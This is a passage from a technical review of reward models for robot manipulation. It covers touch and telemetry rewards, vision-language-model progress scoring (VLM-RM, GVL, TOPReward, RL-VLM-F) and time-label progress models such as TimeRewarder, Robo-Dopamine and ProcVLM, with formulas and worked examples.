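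Telemetry accounts for only part of that difference. With a reward only for success, ReinboT already completed an average of 1.74 instructions. The four-factor reward raised this to 1.90, and predicting the return from each factor separately raised it to 2.26. When Zhang and colleagues removed the smoothness factor from the full version, the average fell to 1.90. Removing the sub-goal factor lowered it to 1.87, but that factor mixes joint readings with three image comparisons, and no test separated their effects. Removing the segment factor lowered it most, to 1.79. That factor depends on telemetry because joint velocity and gripper changes define the segments.

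### Learning a reward from touch

TaRL learns its reward from touch alone. A sensor on each of the gripper's two fingers records a map of how the sensor's surface deforms in three dimensions, and a network estimates progress from the sequence of maps. The network is trained to predict the fraction of time elapsed in successful attempts, as in ReWiND, and 0 throughout failed ones. Its training also includes successful recordings that partly run backward, with targets that fall during the reversed part.

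In simulation, Wu and colleagues trained one such model per task on 200 successful and 800 failed attempts. They added its score to a basic reward for reaching, lifting, moving and placing the object. On a nut-threading task, the policy's success rate rose from 34% to 56%. Part of that gain may come from filling a gap in the basic reward, from which they had deliberately omitted any term for a firm grasp or precise contact.

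They also tried a hand-made touch-based detector on the same task, which gave a reward whenever the robot was holding the object. The policy learned more slowly than with TaRL because the detector's reward didn't distinguish good behavior from bad after the grasp. Detecting a grasp correctly therefore helps with only part of the task.

On a real robot, Wu and colleagues trained the reward model for each task on 40 successful and 40 failed attempts, all steered by a person. They trained policies on another 180 recordings per task, some with only a person's success labels and others with TaRL's scores as well. Adding the scores raised the success rate for picking up a cube from 37% to 97%. In a second task, the success rate rose by 45 percentage points for picking up a peg but by only 10 points for inserting it. Like ReinboT, these policies learned only from fixed recordings.

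Touch and video were useful at different times. In one simulated gear-assembly attempt, ReWiND's video-based score rose quickly but stopped rising when the hand reached the object, while the touch score kept rising until the task was complete. Adding both scores to the reward sped up learning and substantially increased success on peg insertion.

### Limits of sensor data

A TaRL model trained only on placing boxes also improved training on placing cans, because the contact patterns were similar enough. That similarity also makes touch a poor way to tell whether the robot has picked up the right object. If the instruction is to place a box and the robot places a can, the touch score may still rise.

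Simple sensor rules need thresholds that people usually have to set for each robot and object. A rule that treats a gripper opening below 1 cm as empty works for a 4 cm cube but would reject a correctly held towel. Thresholds for motor current depend on the motor, and the velocity that counts as a pause depends on the arm and its sensor noise. TaRL avoids a fixed force threshold by dividing all the readings in a sequence by the largest one. This removes the absolute force, so a gentle grip and a crushing one can look the same if they follow the same pattern.

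The evidence for adding telemetry to generated rewards is limited. SARM's comparison covers one task, and its result depends on how one reads a table, while TaRL needs success labels and a new model for each task. Of the 114 methods Liang and colleagues survey, only about ten take proprioception as an input, and the survey's list of input types omits touch and force. General-purpose reward models such as RoboReward and Robometer use video and a task description. Video is easier to share between robots, since seven joint angles from one arm don't fit an arm with six joints, and different touch sensors produce different kinds of data.

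## Scoring progress with an off-the-shelf vision-language model

Vision-language models (VLMs) are trained on general collections of images, video and text, and several methods use them to score robot recordings without further training. The methods differ mainly in how they get a score from the model. Some measure how well an image matches a sentence, and others ask for a percentage or read the probability of a single word in the answer. Another approach asks the model which of two images is better and fits a reward to many such answers. All of these methods need a written task description.

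### Similarity between an image and a sentence

VLM-RM, the oldest of the four methods described here, uses CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text. Both encoders turn their input into a vector of the same length. CLIP's training pulls the vectors of matching pictures and captions together and pushes mismatched ones apart. For the cube task, VLM-RM would encode "a red cube in a bowl" once and then encode each camera image as it arrives. The reward is the cosine similarity between the text vector *g* and the image vector *s*:

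$$R_{\text{CLIP}} = \frac{g \cdot s}{\|g\|\,\|s\|}$$

Much of this similarity has nothing to do with progress. The image contains a cube and a bowl from the first second to the last, and the lighting affects the image vector too. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added an optional second sentence, the baseline, that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a red cube and a bowl on a table". With all vectors scaled to length 1, the corrected reward is

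$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\alpha\,\text{proj}_L\, s + (1-\alpha)\,s - g\big\|^2$$

Here *L* is the line through the baseline vector and the goal vector, and $\text{proj}_L\,s$ is the point on that line closest to *s*. With α = 0, the formula gives the plain cosine similarity. To see what α does, split the distance from *s* to *g* into a part along the line, $d_\parallel$, and a part at right angles to it, $d_\perp$:

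$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[d_\parallel^2 + (1-\alpha)^2\, d_\perp^2\right]$$

Suppose two images show the cube in the same place under different lighting, so $d_\parallel$ is 0.5 for both, but $d_\perp$ is 0.8 for one and 1.0 for the other. Plain similarity gives them scores of 0.555 and 0.375. With α = 0.5, the scores are 0.795 and 0.75, so the effect of the lighting is a quarter as large. However, the line between the two sentences may not capture everything that matters, and a high α then also removes useful information.

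Rocamonde and colleagues tested the method on a simulated humanoid robot that had to take up eight poses, each described in one sentence. One of the researchers judged an attempt successful if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. The robot learned five poses, including kneeling and doing the splits, with a 100% success rate. It succeeded at "hands on hips" 64% of the time and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. The researchers suspect that CLIP could not tell the two arm poses from ordinary standing, and that the simulated robot's round feet may have made standing on one leg impossible. The reward was plain similarity, without the baseline sentence. These results are close to a best case, because the researchers tested the version of each policy with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs.

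Success depended heavily on how the simulation looked. The success rate for kneeling was 36% with the simulator's original graphics, 91% with more realistic textures, and 100% with a better camera position as well. A person made both changes, so the method needed more human input than a sentence describing the task.

Larger models gave better rewards. Of four CLIP models, only the largest gave a reward that worked for training the robot to kneel, and policies trained with the other three never succeeded. Yet agreement between the reward and human labels improved steadily with model size, so it would have been hard to predict which model would be the first to work. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) also found that larger CLIP-type models gave more accurate rewards and more capable policies, in two other visual environments.

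A pose is easy to score by similarity because a single image shows all of it, but object handling is harder. In *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), policies trained with CLIP rewards solved only the simplest of seven simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart, and did poorly at pulling out a drawer or folding a cloth.

### Asking for a percentage

A VLM that answers in text can estimate how complete the task is. If it is sent one frame at a time, each estimate is independent of the others, and nothing keeps the scale consistent. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach with Gemini 1.5 Pro on successful robot recordings. The scores were almost unrelated to frame order, with a value-order correlation (the rank correlation between score and time) of −0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement.

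When a VLM receives the whole video in order, it returns steadily rising progress percentages for nearly every video, whether the robot succeeds or fails. Ma and colleagues suggest that models trained on ordered video learn to use frame order as a cue. An answer of 5%, 10%, 15% and so on is right for most successful demonstrations, and the model can produce it without using the images.

Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), removes the cue by shuffling 30 frames sampled from a recording. It sends them to the VLM in a single request for a whole-number percentage for each frame. The VLM writes the percentages one after another, so each answer can take account of all the frames and the earlier answers. Software then puts the scores back in the original order. On the same kind of recordings as before, the correlation was 0.74.

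The prompt still labels the first frame of the recording as the start. Without that label, the direction of time can be ambiguous, because the cube recording played backwards looks like a robot taking a cube out of a bowl. Schroeder and colleagues reproduce the prompt, which also includes a warning that the robot may be unskilled and may move away from the goal, and allows negative percentages.

GVL works without examples, but examples help. On 250 difficult tasks for a two-armed robot, the median correlation was 0.12 without any. Adding one shuffled demonstration of the same task, with each frame labeled by the percentage of the recording that had elapsed, raised it to 0.37. Videos of people doing the task by hand also worked as examples.

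GVL typically fails by giving erratic scores when the images don't show progress clearly. Shuffling the frames makes this worse in one respect, because it removes the motion between neighboring frames that might clarify an ambiguous image. Ma and colleagues also note that tasks such as wiping and stirring have no single correct order of frames.

### Reading the probability of an answer

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it computes a probability for every possible next token before choosing one. A written percentage discards most of this information. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, use the probability itself. Their prompt contains the recording so far and a statement that the video shows a robot completing the named task, and it asks whether the statement is true. The reward at time *t* is the logarithm of the probability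 that the next token is "True":

$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{video up to } t,\ \text{instruction})$$

The model doesn't have to generate text, so each score takes one pass through the network. Scoring 20 moments takes 20 passes over progressively longer videos. Unlike GVL, the method keeps the frames in order, and the score at second 10 doesn't depend on later frames.

Log-probabilities run from minus infinity to 0. To turn them into a progress score between 0 and 1, TOPReward subtracts the lowest value in the recording and divides by the range. Suppose the values for the cube are −7 at the start, −4 after the grasp and −0.5 once the cube is in the bowl. The grasp then scores (−4 + 7)/6.5 = 0.46. However, this stretches every recording to the full range, so the best moment of a failed attempt scores 1 even if its value never gets above −5. Rescaling also requires the finished recording,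 so the rescaled scores are suitable for drawing a progress curve, but a reward during the attempt has to use the raw values.

Chen, Harrison and colleagues suspected that freely available VLMs had done badly at GVL's task because they are poor at writing numbers, not because they can't interpret the video. With one such model, Qwen3-VL-8B, GVL's correlation was 0.32 on 497 successful recordings of 113 real tasks, and TOPReward's was 0.94. Robometer, a model trained on robot data to score progress, reached 0.86. The comparison with GVL doesn't isolate the effect of avoiding written numbers, because TOPReward also gives the model the frames in order. A score that simply rose as the video went on would do well on this test.

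A second test addresses that concern. For 150 successful recordings, the average raw score was −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with an instruction from another task, so the score depends on the instruction. But telling two different tasks apart is easier than noticing that the robot has picked up the blue cube instead of the red one. TOPReward did much worse on real failures. Liang and colleagues looked at attempts that did not achieve the required effect or broke a condition of the task, and TOPReward scored at least half of them as high at the end as a typical completed attempt.

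TOPReward is also sensitive to the form of the prompt. Chat services wrap each message in markers that show whose turn it is. Adding these markers lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's correlation from 0.945 to 0.500 on three groups of recordings. Google's interface for Gemini requires them, which may partly explain why TOPReward did worse than GVL with Gemini 2.5 Pro on another collection, at 0.43 against 0.57. A larger model didn't reliably help. Qwen3-VL-32B did slightly better than the 8B model on that collection but worse on the 113 tasks.

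Using "True" as the answer word separated successful from failed attempts more clearly than the alternatives did, but making this comparison required recordings with known outcomes. An earlier version measured the probability of the whole instruction and worked less well, likely because "apple" becomes probable as soon as an apple is in view, whether or not the robot has peeled it.

### Comparing two images

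People often find it easier to compare two things than to grade each one, and RL-VLM-F applies this idea to VLMs. It takes two images from the robot's attempts and asks the VLM to describe both and compare them with the goal. In a second request, it gives the VLM that description and asks for a label: 0 if the first image is closer to the goal, 1 if the second is, and −1 if the VLM can't tell. It discards pairs labeled −1.

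These labels don't yet give a reward for a single image. RL-VLM-F therefore trains a small network, *r*, that takes one image and returns a number. It links those numbers to the labels through the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians developed for ranking from paired comparisons:

$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(B) - r(A))}}$$

Training minimizes −log *P* for the image the VLM preferred. Suppose image A shows the cube on the table, image B shows it above the bowl, and the untrained network scores them 0.2 and 0.5. The 0.3 gap corresponds to a 0.57 probability that B is preferred. If the VLM prefers B, the loss is 0.55, and training widens the gap. At a gap of 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. A wrong label at that point would give a loss of 2.13, and training on it would narrow the gap.

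If the VLM picks B in 80% of comparisons between images like these, the best-fitting reward gap is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If it picks B in 55% of them, the gap is 0.20. Occasional mistakes therefore shrink the gap without reversing it. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the probabilities, so the rewards have no natural zero and don't indicate whether the task is finished.

While the policy trains on the current reward, the software stores new images. At intervals, it draws random pairs from the store, gets labels for them from the VLM, retrains the reward network and recalculates the reward for all stored experience. Wang and colleagues allowed between 500 and 20,000 pairs per task, with two VLM requests per pair. After that, the small network scores every step without the VLM.

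On all seven simulated tasks, RL-VLM-F did better than the other methods that used only images and a text description. On six of them, it matched or exceeded the result of training on preference labels computed from the simulator's reward. It also beat a version in which the same VLM gave each image a score from 0 to 1. On the drawer task, most of those scores were 0, so a network trained on them learned to always output 0.

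The human input was one sentence per task plus some scene preparation. On the three robot-arm tasks, Wang and colleagues made the robot invisible in the images so that the VLM would focus on the object, moved the camera, and started the gripper close to its target. The policies also received exact object positions from the simulator. A real robot would have none of these advantages by default, although software can remove the robot from a camera image.

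The VLM made most of its mistakes on pairs of similar images. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes mistakes to similar images, as well as to details that the VLM misses. In one example, the VLM described a football as out of view when it was already in the goal, and preferred the other image. Repeating the question may not correct this kind of mistake, since the VLM can miss the same detail each time.

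*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) measured the effect of wrong labels on a simulated door-opening task by replacing the VLM with a program that gave correct labels a fixed share of the time. When fewer than half of the labels were correct, the policy tended to learn more slowly at first than with a sparse reward, because the added reward steered it away from the goal. The program's mistakes were random, which probably harms learning less than the repeated mistakes of a real VLM.

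Several later methods try to get more from each comparison. *SPEAR* (2026) predicts which pairs of images the VLM will be able to tell apart and asks only about the informative ones of those. It starts training with a provisional reward generated by the VLM, so that the first images are varied enough to compare. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) has the VLM rank a list of images. A ranking of four images contains six pairwise comparisons. The Plackett–Luce formula extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) combines comparisons with absolute scores. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) skips the reward network and trains the policy directly on the preferences.

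### Why scores jump between neighboring frames

Two nearly identical frames, a tenth of a second apart, can get noticeably different scores. If the model scores each frame in a separate request, each score has its own error. The percentage it writes can also switch from 60 to 80 when the two answers are almost equally probable, and a small movement of the arm can hide the cube. The network in RL-VLM-F gives smoother results than separate requests might, but Wang and colleagues still found many small dips in its reward during a perfect attempt.

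These jumps matter because many methods use the change in score as the reward. During the carry, the cube's true progress rises by 0.05 per second. If each score has a random error of about 0.05, the difference between two scores has an error of about 0.07. With one score per second, this error is larger than the true change. With ten scores per second, the true change between consecutive scores is 0.005, and the error is 14 times as large.

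Scoring errors mostly cancel over a whole attempt. Each intermediate score adds to one reward and subtracts from the next, so without discounting, the total is wrong only by the errors in the first and last scores. Scores useless for judging single actions can therefore still rank whole attempts fairly well. Averaging over many similar moments also helps, but it takes about 50 to reduce the error from 0.07 to 0.01. If the scorer always overrates a particular view, averaging doesn't remove that error.

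The effect also appears in weighted imitation, which gives more weight to actions that seem to make progress. TOPReward multiplies an action's weight by $e^{0.2\,\Delta r}$, up to a maximum of 2, where Δ*r* is the change in raw score. A spurious rise of 3 gives a weight of 1.82 and the fall that follows gives 0.55, so the policy imitates one action over three times as strongly as the next for no good reason. The weighting still improved on ordinary imitation in all six real tasks that Chen, Harrison and colleagues tried, using 50 demonstrations per task. The gain was 3 points out of 10 in three tasks and between 0.7 and 1.3 points in the other three.

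GVL's results were more mixed. Ma and colleagues tested it on seven real tasks with ten trials each, and found that weighting by its scores helped in four, made no difference in one and hurt in two. Successes fell from 6 to 4 for opening a drawer and from 7 to 4.67 for removing gears. These two tasks had the lowest value-order correlations of the seven, and the overhead camera didn't show progress clearly in either.

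### Pairs of frames or whole sequences

Any VLM that accepts several images can take either two frames at a time or the whole sequence. The table shows what each of the four methods would need for the 20-second cube recording at one frame per second.

| Method | Input to one call | Output | Calls to score the recording | Characteristic error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VLM-RM | One image; the sentence is encoded once | Similarity | 20 for images, 1 for text | Misses small differences in position |
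| GVL | All frames, shuffled | A percentage for each frame | 1 | Erratic scores when the view is unclear |
| TOPReward | The video so far, in order | Log-probability of "True" | 20 | Depends on prompt format; overrates some failures |
| RL-VLM-F | Two images | Which is better | None, after labeling 500 to 20,000 pairs at two calls each | Wrong order for similar images |

Comparing each frame with the next would take 19 calls and 38 images, and the calls could run in parallel. If the cube slips at second 12, the comparison of seconds 12 and 13 shows the loss directly, with no earlier progress in the input to bias the score upward. But neighboring frames are the hardest to tell apart, and errors accumulate when the changes are added up. If the VLM overrates each step by 0.01, the final score is 0.19 too high. Comparing frames further apart makes each judgment easier but the timing less precise.

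A sequence of frames supplies history that a pair lacks. If the instruction is to press a button twice, two images of a finger on the button can't show whether it is the first press or the second. Scoring the frames in one request also puts their scores on the same scale. The drawback is that frame order gives the model a time cue, which is why Ma and colleagues shuffled the frames. Liang and colleagues found that general-purpose VLMs given frames in order rarely reported a loss of progress and missed most real losses. ROVER's three-frame window is a compromise between a pair and a full sequence.

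The choice also depends on when the reward is needed. GVL is efficient for a finished recording, but scoring a live attempt every second would take a new request each time. TOPReward works during the attempt, but without reusing earlier computation it would process 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 images for the cube recording. A pairwise scorer needs only the latest frame and one earlier frame for each score, however long the attempt lasts.

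## Training a progress model on unlabelled video

A model trained specifically to score progress needs many frames with known scores. Robot datasets usually include a task description for each recording but no score for each frame, so many methods use a frame's position in a successful video as its label.

### Time as a label

The simplest target is the fraction of the recording that has elapsed. A network *f* takes the frame $o_t$ and the instruction *g*, and training minimizes the squared error between its output and that fraction:

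$$\mathcal{L} = \Big(f(o_t, g) - \frac{t}{T}\Big)^2$$

For the 20-second cube recording, the target is 0.4 when the grasp ends at second 8 and 0.8 when the cube is in the bowl at second 16. Cutting the recording at second 16 would raise those targets to 0.5 and 1, so it matters where each recording stops.

Squared error pushes the network's prediction toward the average target of frames that look alike. If one person finishes the grasp 0.4 of the way through the recording and another at 0.6, the network learns to predict 0.5 for a finished grasp. Differences in speed therefore partly cancel out over many recordings, but habits that most demonstrators share still affect the predictions.

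Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *TimeRewarder*, give a theoretical reason for using time. Suppose the robot earns −1 at every step until it finishes, with no discounting. Under the best possible policy, the value of a moment is then minus the number of steps left:

$$V^*(s_t) = -(T - t)$$

When a demonstration finishes as fast as possible, the time remaining gives the value exactly. People steering a robot arm rarely work that fast, and using the time remaining as the label makes it wrong by the amount of time they waste.

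A ranking target uses only the order of two frames. Training can use the Bradley–Terry formula, as RL-VLM-F does, but it always treats the later frame as better, so no VLM has to compare the two. Rank2Reward learns its reward from frame order. Slow and fast demonstrations produce the same order, so speed no longer affects the labels, but the labels also don't measure how much progress separates two frames.

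Predicting the signed change between two frames keeps that information. The network takes both images, and its target is the time between them divided by the length of the recording. For seconds 8 and 14 of the cube recording, the target is 0.3, and swapping the images changes it to −0.3.

All three targets still depend on someone leaving out the failures, because *t*/*T* reaches 1 at the end of a failed recording too.

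### Large Reward Models

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied time labels to recordings from 24 sources. Twenty are collections of real robot data, two show people handling objects, and two come from simulators. They took 11 frames from each recording, at every 10% of its length from 0% to 100%, and paired each frame with its percentage and the task description. For the cube recording, that means one frame every two seconds.

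They used these frames to train three separate models, each starting from Qwen3-VL-8B:

- The contrast model compares the current frame with an earlier one. The reward is +1 if it judges the current frame closer to the goal, −1 if it picks the earlier frame, and 0 if it gives no valid answer.
- The progress model scores the current frame with one of eleven values from 0 to 1.
- The completion model answers 1 if the current frame shows a finished task and 0 if not.

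Each model can also take the first frame of the attempt as a reference. All three output ordinary text, which a simple program converts into a number.

Wu and colleagues adapted the VLM with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. For the progress model, they also retrained the parts that process images. They trained both the progress and completion models by ordinary fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the correct text. The progress model's training text described the physical evidence before giving the score, but in use the model outputs only the score.

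The contrast model learned by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses. Here $y_w$ is the response that agrees with the order of the frames and $y_l$ is the one that doesn't:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, $\pi_0$ is the probability under the original model, σ is the same S-shaped function as in Bradley–Terry, and β is a scaling factor. Minimizing this loss makes the correct response more probable relative to the wrong one than it was in the original model. The two frames appear in random order, so the model can't succeed by always picking the second.

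On held-out frames, training reduced the progress model's average error from 0.378 to 0.302. That is still large, since always answering 0.5 would give an average error of 0.273 if the test frames are spread evenly over the eleven labels. Some of the error probably comes from the labels, because one image can't show how quickly a particular person worked. More encouragingly, within single attempts by the starting policy, the progress scores had an average correlation of 0.58 with the simulator's own measurements.

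Wu and colleagues mainly tested whether the scores could improve a policy. They took π0.5, which had already learned by imitation, and trained it for about 768,000 more steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The tasks came from ManiSkill3, a simulated benchmark that the reward models had not trained on. A new score was computed every ten steps and used as the reward until the next one.

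The starting policy succeeded 55.6% of the time. Training on the simulator's own reward, computed from the true state, raised this to 60.7%. The models' rewards gave these success rates:

| Reward | Qwen3-VL before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress | 54.4% | 58.9% |
| Completion | 57.6% | 57.0% |
| Contrast | 53.3% | 56.6% |

The trained progress model therefore produced about two-thirds as much improvement as the simulator's reward. It also outperformed three other scorers in the same setup: Robometer (57.4%), RoboReward (53.4%) and TOPReward (51.1%). Adding the three rewards together gave 55.3%, no better than the starting policy.

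These differences are small enough that a second training run might change the order. Each figure comes from one training run, evaluated with five random seeds, and the starting policy's results had a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points across seeds. The original VLM's completion judgments did as well as the trained ones, so time labels appear to have added nothing to judging completion.

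The progress model is also faster, taking about 0.36 seconds per score on one GPU, while the contrast model takes about seven seconds because it writes out a comparison first. Requesting scores every 5 or 16 steps instead of every 10 changed the progress model's result by only one or two points.

Wu and colleagues also used the progress model to select real recordings for imitation. For each of four tasks, they collected 60 attempts by a starting policy, scored up to ten frames from each attempt, and averaged that attempt's three highest scores. They repeated the best attempts in the training data, cut others off shortly after their highest-scoring frame, and discarded the worst. The table shows the number of successes in 60 trials after training.

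| Task | Starting policy | Selection by original VLM | Selection by progress model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 23 | 27 | 34 |
| Stack a can on a cube | 26 | 19 | 33 |
| Open a drawer | 28 | 11 | 37 |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 5 | 57 | 53 |

Selecting attempts with the progress model helped on every task, while selecting them with the original VLM made two policies worse. The large gain on the tissue task can't be due to time labels, because the original VLM did slightly better on that task. Wu and colleagues didn't compare either method with keeping the attempts a person had marked as successful.

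### Pauses and steps backward

If the person steering the robot stops for five seconds halfway through the carry, from second 11 to second 16, the recording lasts 25 seconds instead of 20. The time label rises from 11/25 = 0.44 to 16/25 = 0.64 during the pause, which counts as 0.2 progress even though nothing moves. The pause also changes the labels in the rest of the recording. The grasp, for example, now ends at 0.32 instead of 0.40.

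A network's input determines how much of this error it learns. A network that takes one image can't distinguish the start of the pause from the end, so it learns the average, 0.54, for the whole pause. The score then jumps by about 0.1 when the arm reaches that position and again when it leaves. A network that takes the video so far can detect how long the arm has been still and learn to raise the score throughout the pause. A policy rewarded for rises in that score could gain 0.2 in reward by waiting.

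A pause in one recording out of a hundred does little harm. But if most people pause to aim just before closing the gripper, hovering over the cube gets a large share of the score in nearly every recording.

Some methods try to stop the network from using time as a shortcut. According to Liang and colleagues, ReWiND marks only the first frame with its position in the sequence, which makes it harder for the network to count frames. World Value Models, another method in their survey, repeats some frames during training, so the network also learns from stretches where nothing happens.

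A step backward causes a different error. Suppose that in a 24-second recording, the gripper closes on a corner of the cube at second 8. The person opens it, backs away until second 10, and has a good grip by second 12. While the gripper lets go and moves away, the time label rises from 8/24 = 0.33 to 10/24 = 0.42. The attempt did advance in the sense that backing away was the right decision. But a poor grip and a good one can look almost the same on camera, so the network may learn to reward the robot for letting go of a cube it was holding properly.

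### Predicting the change between two frames

TimeRewarder trains a network on the signed change between two frames. For frames *u* and *v* of a recording with *T* frames, the target is

$$d_{uv} = \frac{v-u}{T-1}$$

which ranges from −1 to 1. Training includes pairs in both orders, so the network learns from examples of lost progress even though every recording succeeded.

Using both orders also helps with pauses. Two identical images from the start and end of the five-second pause have a target of 0.2 in one order and −0.2 in the other. If training uses both orders equally often, the targets average 0, which is correct. The pause still distorts the targets for pairs with one frame before it and one after. Seconds 10 and 17 have only two seconds of movement between them, so their target would be 2/20 = 0.10 without the pause, but it is 7/25 = 0.28. The step backward is still mislabeled as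 progress, because the frames in which the gripper backs away come later in the video.

The gap between the two frames is random, with probability inversely proportional to its length. On the cube recording at one frame per second, a one-second gap has a 28% chance and a 20-second gap 1.4%. If every gap were one second, the answer would always be 0.05 or −0.05, and the network would only have to tell forward from backward. Varying the gap makes it also judge the amount of change. Short gaps are more common because the policy's reward depends on neighboring frames.

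The network predicts the number as a set of probabilities over 20 bins that cover the range from −1 to 1. The training target splits its weight between the two nearest bins. If those bins stand for 0.05 and 0.15, a target of 0.12 puts 30% on the first and 70% on the second. When Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with direct regression, results fell sharply on tasks with a long preparation and a brief decisive movement, such as lifting a ball, because regression smoothed over that movement.

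During reinforcement learning, the reward is the predicted change from one frame to the next plus a bonus for success:

$$r_t = \hat d_{t,t+1} + \alpha \cdot \text{success}_t$$

Liu and colleagues tested this on ten Meta-World tasks, with 100 successful videos for each. Policies came close to perfect success on nine tasks within 200,000 steps. On nine tasks, they also outperformed policies trained with the benchmark's hand-written dense reward. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the hand-written reward often giving little guidance before the robot touches the object.

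Training without the backward pairs greatly reduced performance on two tasks in which the robot often misses its grasp, because the network scored missed grasps as partial progress. Removing the preference for short gaps reduced performance on tasks that need precise movement.

Scripts that come with the benchmark generated these videos, so people had to write the scripts but not steer the robot. The method also needs the success signal, which the simulator provided. Without it, no policy succeeded within 200,000 steps, though some had begun to complete parts of their task. On a real robot, a person or another model would have to supply that signal.

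TimeRewarder can also learn from videos of people. On three tasks, Liu and colleagues combined 20 videos of people doing the task with a single video from the simulator. Success rates were low with either source alone and much higher with both.

The method has trouble with movements that go back and forth. A robot hand may pass the same point on its way to open a drawer and again after putting something inside. If the first moment is four steps from the end and the second is one step away, a network that takes single images learns to predict the average, 2.5 steps, for both. Liu and colleagues suggest giving it several recent frames instead.

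### Signed hops and several cameras

*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also compares two moments, but its labels require much more human work because people have to mark the frames that separate the sub-tasks in each recording. Software then takes the same number of samples from every sub-task and spaces progress evenly over them. If the cube recording ends when the cube is in the bowl, each of its four sub-tasks is worth 0.25. The five-second pause lengthens the carry to 11 seconds, so the pause adds 0.25 × 5/11 = 0.11 to progress, while *t*/*T* would add 5/21 = 0.24.

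The model's target is a "hop", which is the change in progress Φ relative to the distance still available in that direction:

$$H(p,q) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\Phi_q - \Phi_p}{1-\Phi_p} & \text{if } q \text{ is later} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\Phi_q - \Phi_p}{\Phi_p} & \text{if } q \text{ is earlier}\end{cases}$$

Moving from 0.6 to 0.7 covers a quarter of the remaining distance, so the hop is 0.25. Falling from 0.7 to 0.3 loses 0.4 of the 0.7 already gained, so the hop is −0.57. Scaling changes this way keeps the running total between 0 and 1. At a progress of 0.9, an unscaled predicted change of +0.15 would bring the total to 1.05, while the largest possible hop, 1, would bring it to exactly 1.

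Errors can still build up as the model adds one hop to the next. Robo-Dopamine therefore averages three estimates: the running total, a single hop from the starting images to the current ones, and a single hop backward from a picture of the goal. An optional version changes progress less when the last two estimates disagree, because Tan and colleagues found that they tend to diverge in unfamiliar situations.

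The model takes images from several cameras at once, usually including one on the robot's wrist, so the cube may still be visible when the gripper hides it from the front. During training, the software randomly leaves out cameras so that the model doesn't depend on any one of them.

Tan and colleagues balanced the training pairs by hop size, because random pairs would mostly show small forward steps. For each size, they included both short and long gaps in time, so that the pairs show the same amount of progress at different speeds. In about 5% of the pairs, the two moments are so close together that the label is 0.

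Tan and colleagues adapt the model to a new task by fine-tuning it on one demonstration provided by a person. On eight real tasks, policies trained with a person in the loop averaged 95% success after about 150 practice attempts. ConRFT, a sparse-reward method, averaged 68%. The two systems used different learning algorithms, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. In simulation, the dense reward barely changed the final success rate (81.0% against 79.9%) but cut the attempts needed to get near it from 560 to 395.

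On three of the real tasks, the full system averaged 85% success. Using only the running total lowered this to 70%, and skipping the new demonstration lowered it to 63%. Replacing potential-based shaping with a reward equal to the rise in progress caused the largest drop, to 41%.

### Labels based on the remaining steps

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ProcVLM*, replace elapsed time with a label based on the task's steps and on visible change. A large VLM first watches each recording, lists its sub-tasks and gives their start and end times. The label is then

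$$p(t) = \frac{\sum_{\tau \le t} w(\tau)\,r(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau \le T} w(\tau)\,r(\tau)}$$

The weight *w* determines each sub-task's share of the total. It is the sub-task's length divided by the average sub-task length, limited to between 0.75 and 1.25. The factor *r* divides that share among the sub-task's frames according to how much each frame differs from the previous one.

If the cube recording ends at second 16, its sub-tasks last 6, 2, 6 and 2 seconds, an average of 4. Dividing each length by the average gives ratios of 1.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5, which the limits change to 1.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 0.75. The shares are therefore about 0.31, 0.19, 0.31 and 0.19, close to the weights that a designer chose by hand for the same task. Adding the five-second pause raises the carry's share only to 0.32. The label barely rises during the pause because the images barely change.

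ProcVLM, the model trained on these labels, first lists the actions that remain, and a separate part of the network then calculates the score. Halfway through the carry, the list would be "carry, release". If the cube slips, the list should grow to four actions, which the network can use to lower the score. Calculating the score separately also avoids the round numbers that language models tend to generate.

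Feng and colleagues labeled about 400,000 recordings from 30 datasets this way. People then selected about 15,000 whose sub-task times matched the video closely, and the model trained further on those. In a test on new tasks, removing the written list of actions made the scores only slightly worse, while skipping training on the large collection nearly doubled the error on failed attempts. Neither experiment compares the new labels with *t*/*T*, so the benefit of the large collection may come from the amount of data rather than the labels.

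For reinforcement learning, Feng and colleagues adapted ProcVLM to each task with two demonstrations whose stages a person had marked. They compared it with Robometer and Robo-Dopamine on two simulated tasks. All three led to similar success rates on the easier task. On the harder one, ProcVLM did best and Robo-Dopamine barely improved on the starting policy.

In a bowl-stacking task on a real robot, Feng and colleagues used the scores to mark which parts of 50 demonstrations were worth imitating. The demonstrations contained repeated attempts to grasp a bowl, which ordinary imitation copies along with everything else. After 5,000 training steps, their method had a success score of 62.5%, compared with 37.5% for ordinary imitation. After 10,000 steps, the gap had narrowed, with scores of 83.3% and 70.8%.

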